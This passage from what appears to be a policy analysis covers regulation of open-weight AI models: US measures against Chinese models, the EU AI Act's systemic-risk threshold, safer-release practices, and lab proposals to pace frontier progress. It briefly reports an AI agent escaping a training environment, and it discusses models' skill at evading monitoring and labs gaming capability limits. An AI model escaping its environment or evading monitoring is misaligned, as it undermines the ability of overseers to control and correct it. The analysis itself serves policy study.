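The mildest plan would require companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. It would apply to companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the plan as a way to discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Two House committee chairmen had also sent letters to Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and the maker of Cursor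 as part of an investigation into their use of Chinese models.

These efforts had not visibly reduced demand. Chinese models took the top three places on OpenRouter in October, and Reuters found in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

On 24 November the Commerce Department put a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the firm Megaspeed on the Entity List, citing suspected diversion of AI chips to China (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alibaba denies that the subsidiary diverted any restricted chips and plans to contest the listing. Chip restrictions can slow the training of future models, but they don't limit access to models that anyone can already download.

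### What a ban can reach after release

The Entity List requires a licence to send controlled goods and technology to a listed company. It does not by itself forbid an American to download a file that the company has given away. Some coverage, including the Axios report as relayed in July, overstates the list's effect by suggesting that listing a Chinese lab would effectively block American access to its technology. A listing would still make many lawyers nervous, and it could disrupt the agreements that large hosting companies need with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3.

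The Commerce Department has a more suitable power, which lets it prohibit transactions involving technology from foreign adversaries. It used this power in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software. A similar ban on Chinese models could stop American cloud companies from hosting them and American businesses from building products on them. Most large companies would obey, because they answer to auditors and customers and have a reputation to protect.

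A ban would have much less effect on a criminal with a copy on a private disk, or on anyone outside the United States. People could also keep using the versions they had already downloaded. A ban would therefore harm law-abiding users more over time, as they missed each new release, while attackers could download the new models from foreign sites.

Models derived from restricted ones are also difficult to regulate. The FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model, which could exclude a product like Cursor's Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5. Section 1651 goes further and covers models substantially derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. Investigators can often recognise a fine-tuned model by comparing its weights with the original's. Distillation copies no weights, so unless the developer kept records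 or admitted it, a contractor might not know that its model was trained on Qwen's answers.

A ban on Chinese models would also change where displaced users go. An American company that lost access to a closed model would have to choose another closed one or an American open model. The best American open model was about six months behind the frontier in early December, so more companies would probably stay with closed providers. Nvidia and others are trying to improve the American alternatives. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, whose first open-weight model, Beam, came out in October. Users in other countries could still choose Chinese models, so a US ban would do little to reduce displacement abroad.

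### The EU AI Act's exemption and its limit

The EU AI Act also makes an exception for open models, but not for the most capable ones. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models for regulators and for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to provide the documentation, but they must still meet the other two requirements.

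To qualify, a developer has to publish the model's weights and information about its structure and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Kimi K3's licence requires such an agreement from larger companies that sell access to the model, so Kimi K3 probably does not qualify.

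The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3 would cross the threshold if trained on about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the earlier and smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion, so K3 very probably exceeds the threshold.

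Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Some of these duties work poorly for open models. Protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and a developer may never learn of an incident involving a copy on someone else's computer. Testing is more useful because the developer can do it before release.

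Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. An order could stop a developer's own service and discourage European hosts from offering the model, but it could not remove private copies. A developer can avoid the rules with a licence that excludes Europeans, as the licences for some of Meta's 2024 Llama models did. European companies that obey the licence then lose access to the model, while everyone else can still download it.

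The European approach avoids the largest gap in the American one, since a lab cannot escape safety tests by publishing a very capable model. But it uses computation as a proxy for danger, so a smaller model fine-tuned to find security flaws could fall below the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission would have to designate it individually.

### Whether China will restrict its own releases

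China has more direct influence over the strongest open models than the US or the EU, because most of the developers of those models are Chinese. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to register services they offer to the Chinese public and to assess the services' security, with a strong emphasis on political content. The rules target services, not the publication of weights for use abroad. China's export-control list has also included some AI technologies since 2020, which could give officials a legal basis for stopping a release.

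No public rule appears to use that power to restrict open weights. Xi Jinping's July commitment to open source suggests the opposite approach, and China would lose foreign users of its models if it restricted releases. The nearest thing to restraint has come from a company, Z.ai, which delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. Officials might become more cautious if an attacker used a Chinese model against Chinese systems, or if a Chinese lab took the lead and had more to lose by sharing its work.

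### Four ways to make open releases safer

Testing before release can find dangerous abilities while the developer can still withhold the weights. Testers have to try the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them, and should also fine-tune it for harmful tasks, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. CAISI and AISI published their tests of Kimi K3 four days before the weights came out. This gave defenders a little notice, but neither institute could delay the release. Tests also miss abilities that people add later with new tools or training data.

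A staged release gives defenders access first. The developer can watch how people misuse the hosted model and cancel the public release if the results are bad. Z.ai's two weeks were long enough to warn software makers about urgent flaws but too short for most of the repairs, given that Landolt and colleagues assume users take nine weeks just to install a finished fix. A longer stage would protect more systems, but the developer would lose customers if a rival published first. Once the weights are public, the developer has no more control over them than if it had published them on the first day.

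Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the only one of the four that changes the model people download. But anyone who has the missing material can train the model on it or paste it into a prompt. Filtering also protects much less against hacking than against biological misuse.

Limits on hosting apply after release. A government could require cloud companies to check the identity of people who use powerful open models, log their requests and refuse dangerous ones. These rules would reach most users of Kimi K3, because few people own the eight advanced chips it needs. They would miss well-funded attackers with their own hardware and anyone who rents from a foreign host. They would also cover a smaller share of users as chips improve and smaller models catch up. Strict hosting limits could also push users from supervised copies of an open model to unsupervised ones.

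These measures work better together. If a model is filtered, defenders receive it early, and most people use it through a supervised host, each measure has less to catch. But a developer that publishes an unfiltered model the day it is finished removes most of the benefit for everyone, so the result depends heavily on the least careful developer capable of building one.

### Proposals to slow the leading labs

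In November 2026 the two leading American labs discussed limits on their own progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went first, proposing shared limits across the industry (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made the general case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

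OpenAI argues that labs need shared rules because a cautious lab otherwise falls behind. In September, when an AI agent got out of a training environment, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, and it says this pause came "at a real competitive cost". But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it or what would happen to a lab that did not.

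OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining (lower is better). Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, which training tries to reduce. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models, measured on its private code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

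Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal ability index, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

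Kaplan also thinks a lab could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, by making its loss look worse without weakening the model. If a limit covered only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model behavior its developers did not intend. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures would be harder to game as a group, though labs and outside checkers would have to agree on the tests.

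### Whether the limits would hold with open models close behind

A limit on new training does not take away a model that people already use, so at first it would cause much less displacement than the June order did. The trouble would come later, if developers outside the agreement went past the limit. Even the leading labs may not all join. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stresses how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree, and Chinese open developers have not committed to a limit.

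How long a limit would hold depends on how fast followers move once the leaders stop. Let *L* be the lag, and *s* the followers' speed after the leaders stop, as a share of their speed before. Then

time until followers reach the limit = *L* / *s*.

Followers who are four months behind reach the leaders' current level in four months at full speed, eight months at half speed, and sixteen months at a quarter speed.

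Followers will probably keep most of their speed, because they have published important methods of their own and can train models in simulated environments without Claude. They may also need less computing power than many people assume. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each running at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, could do 10²⁶ operations in about 96 days. This estimate leaves out the experiments that come before a successful run, which may take more computing power than the run itself.

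Followers might slow down because they benefit from the leaders' work. Closed labs have made the first advance in each era of language models, and by showing that something is possible, they save others from trying ideas that fail. Followers could still distil models up to the limit, but progress beyond it would depend on their own research. They may also have fewer chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as squeezed in November by tighter US chip controls and American labs' defences against distillation.

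The events of 2026 give some support to this second view. When OpenAI's progress accelerated in February, open developers stayed a few months behind, so they must have sped up at about the same time. They may have done so by learning from the leaders, in which case they would slow down if the leaders stopped. But both groups could also have gained from published research and from using AI to write code, and those gains would continue during a pause. OpenAI's figures also cover only pretraining, so they may exaggerate how much its models as a whole accelerated.

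Open developers may be further behind closed labs than public comparisons suggest. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models, and that the newest, from November, is much stronger than Fable 5.2. In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind the public frontier. If the labs set a limit near the level of their best internal models, open developers would start further behind than that.

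On either view, an agreement among American closed labs alone is more likely to last months than years. Chip controls could extend it by slowing the followers, and an agreement with China could extend it much further. Without either, the leading labs would have to give up the limit or keep it while others passed them.

OpenAI's proposed safeguards would also be difficult to apply to an open model that reached the limit. The company wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A closed lab can monitor its model on every server that runs it, but the developer of an open model has to rely on users to monitor their own copies.
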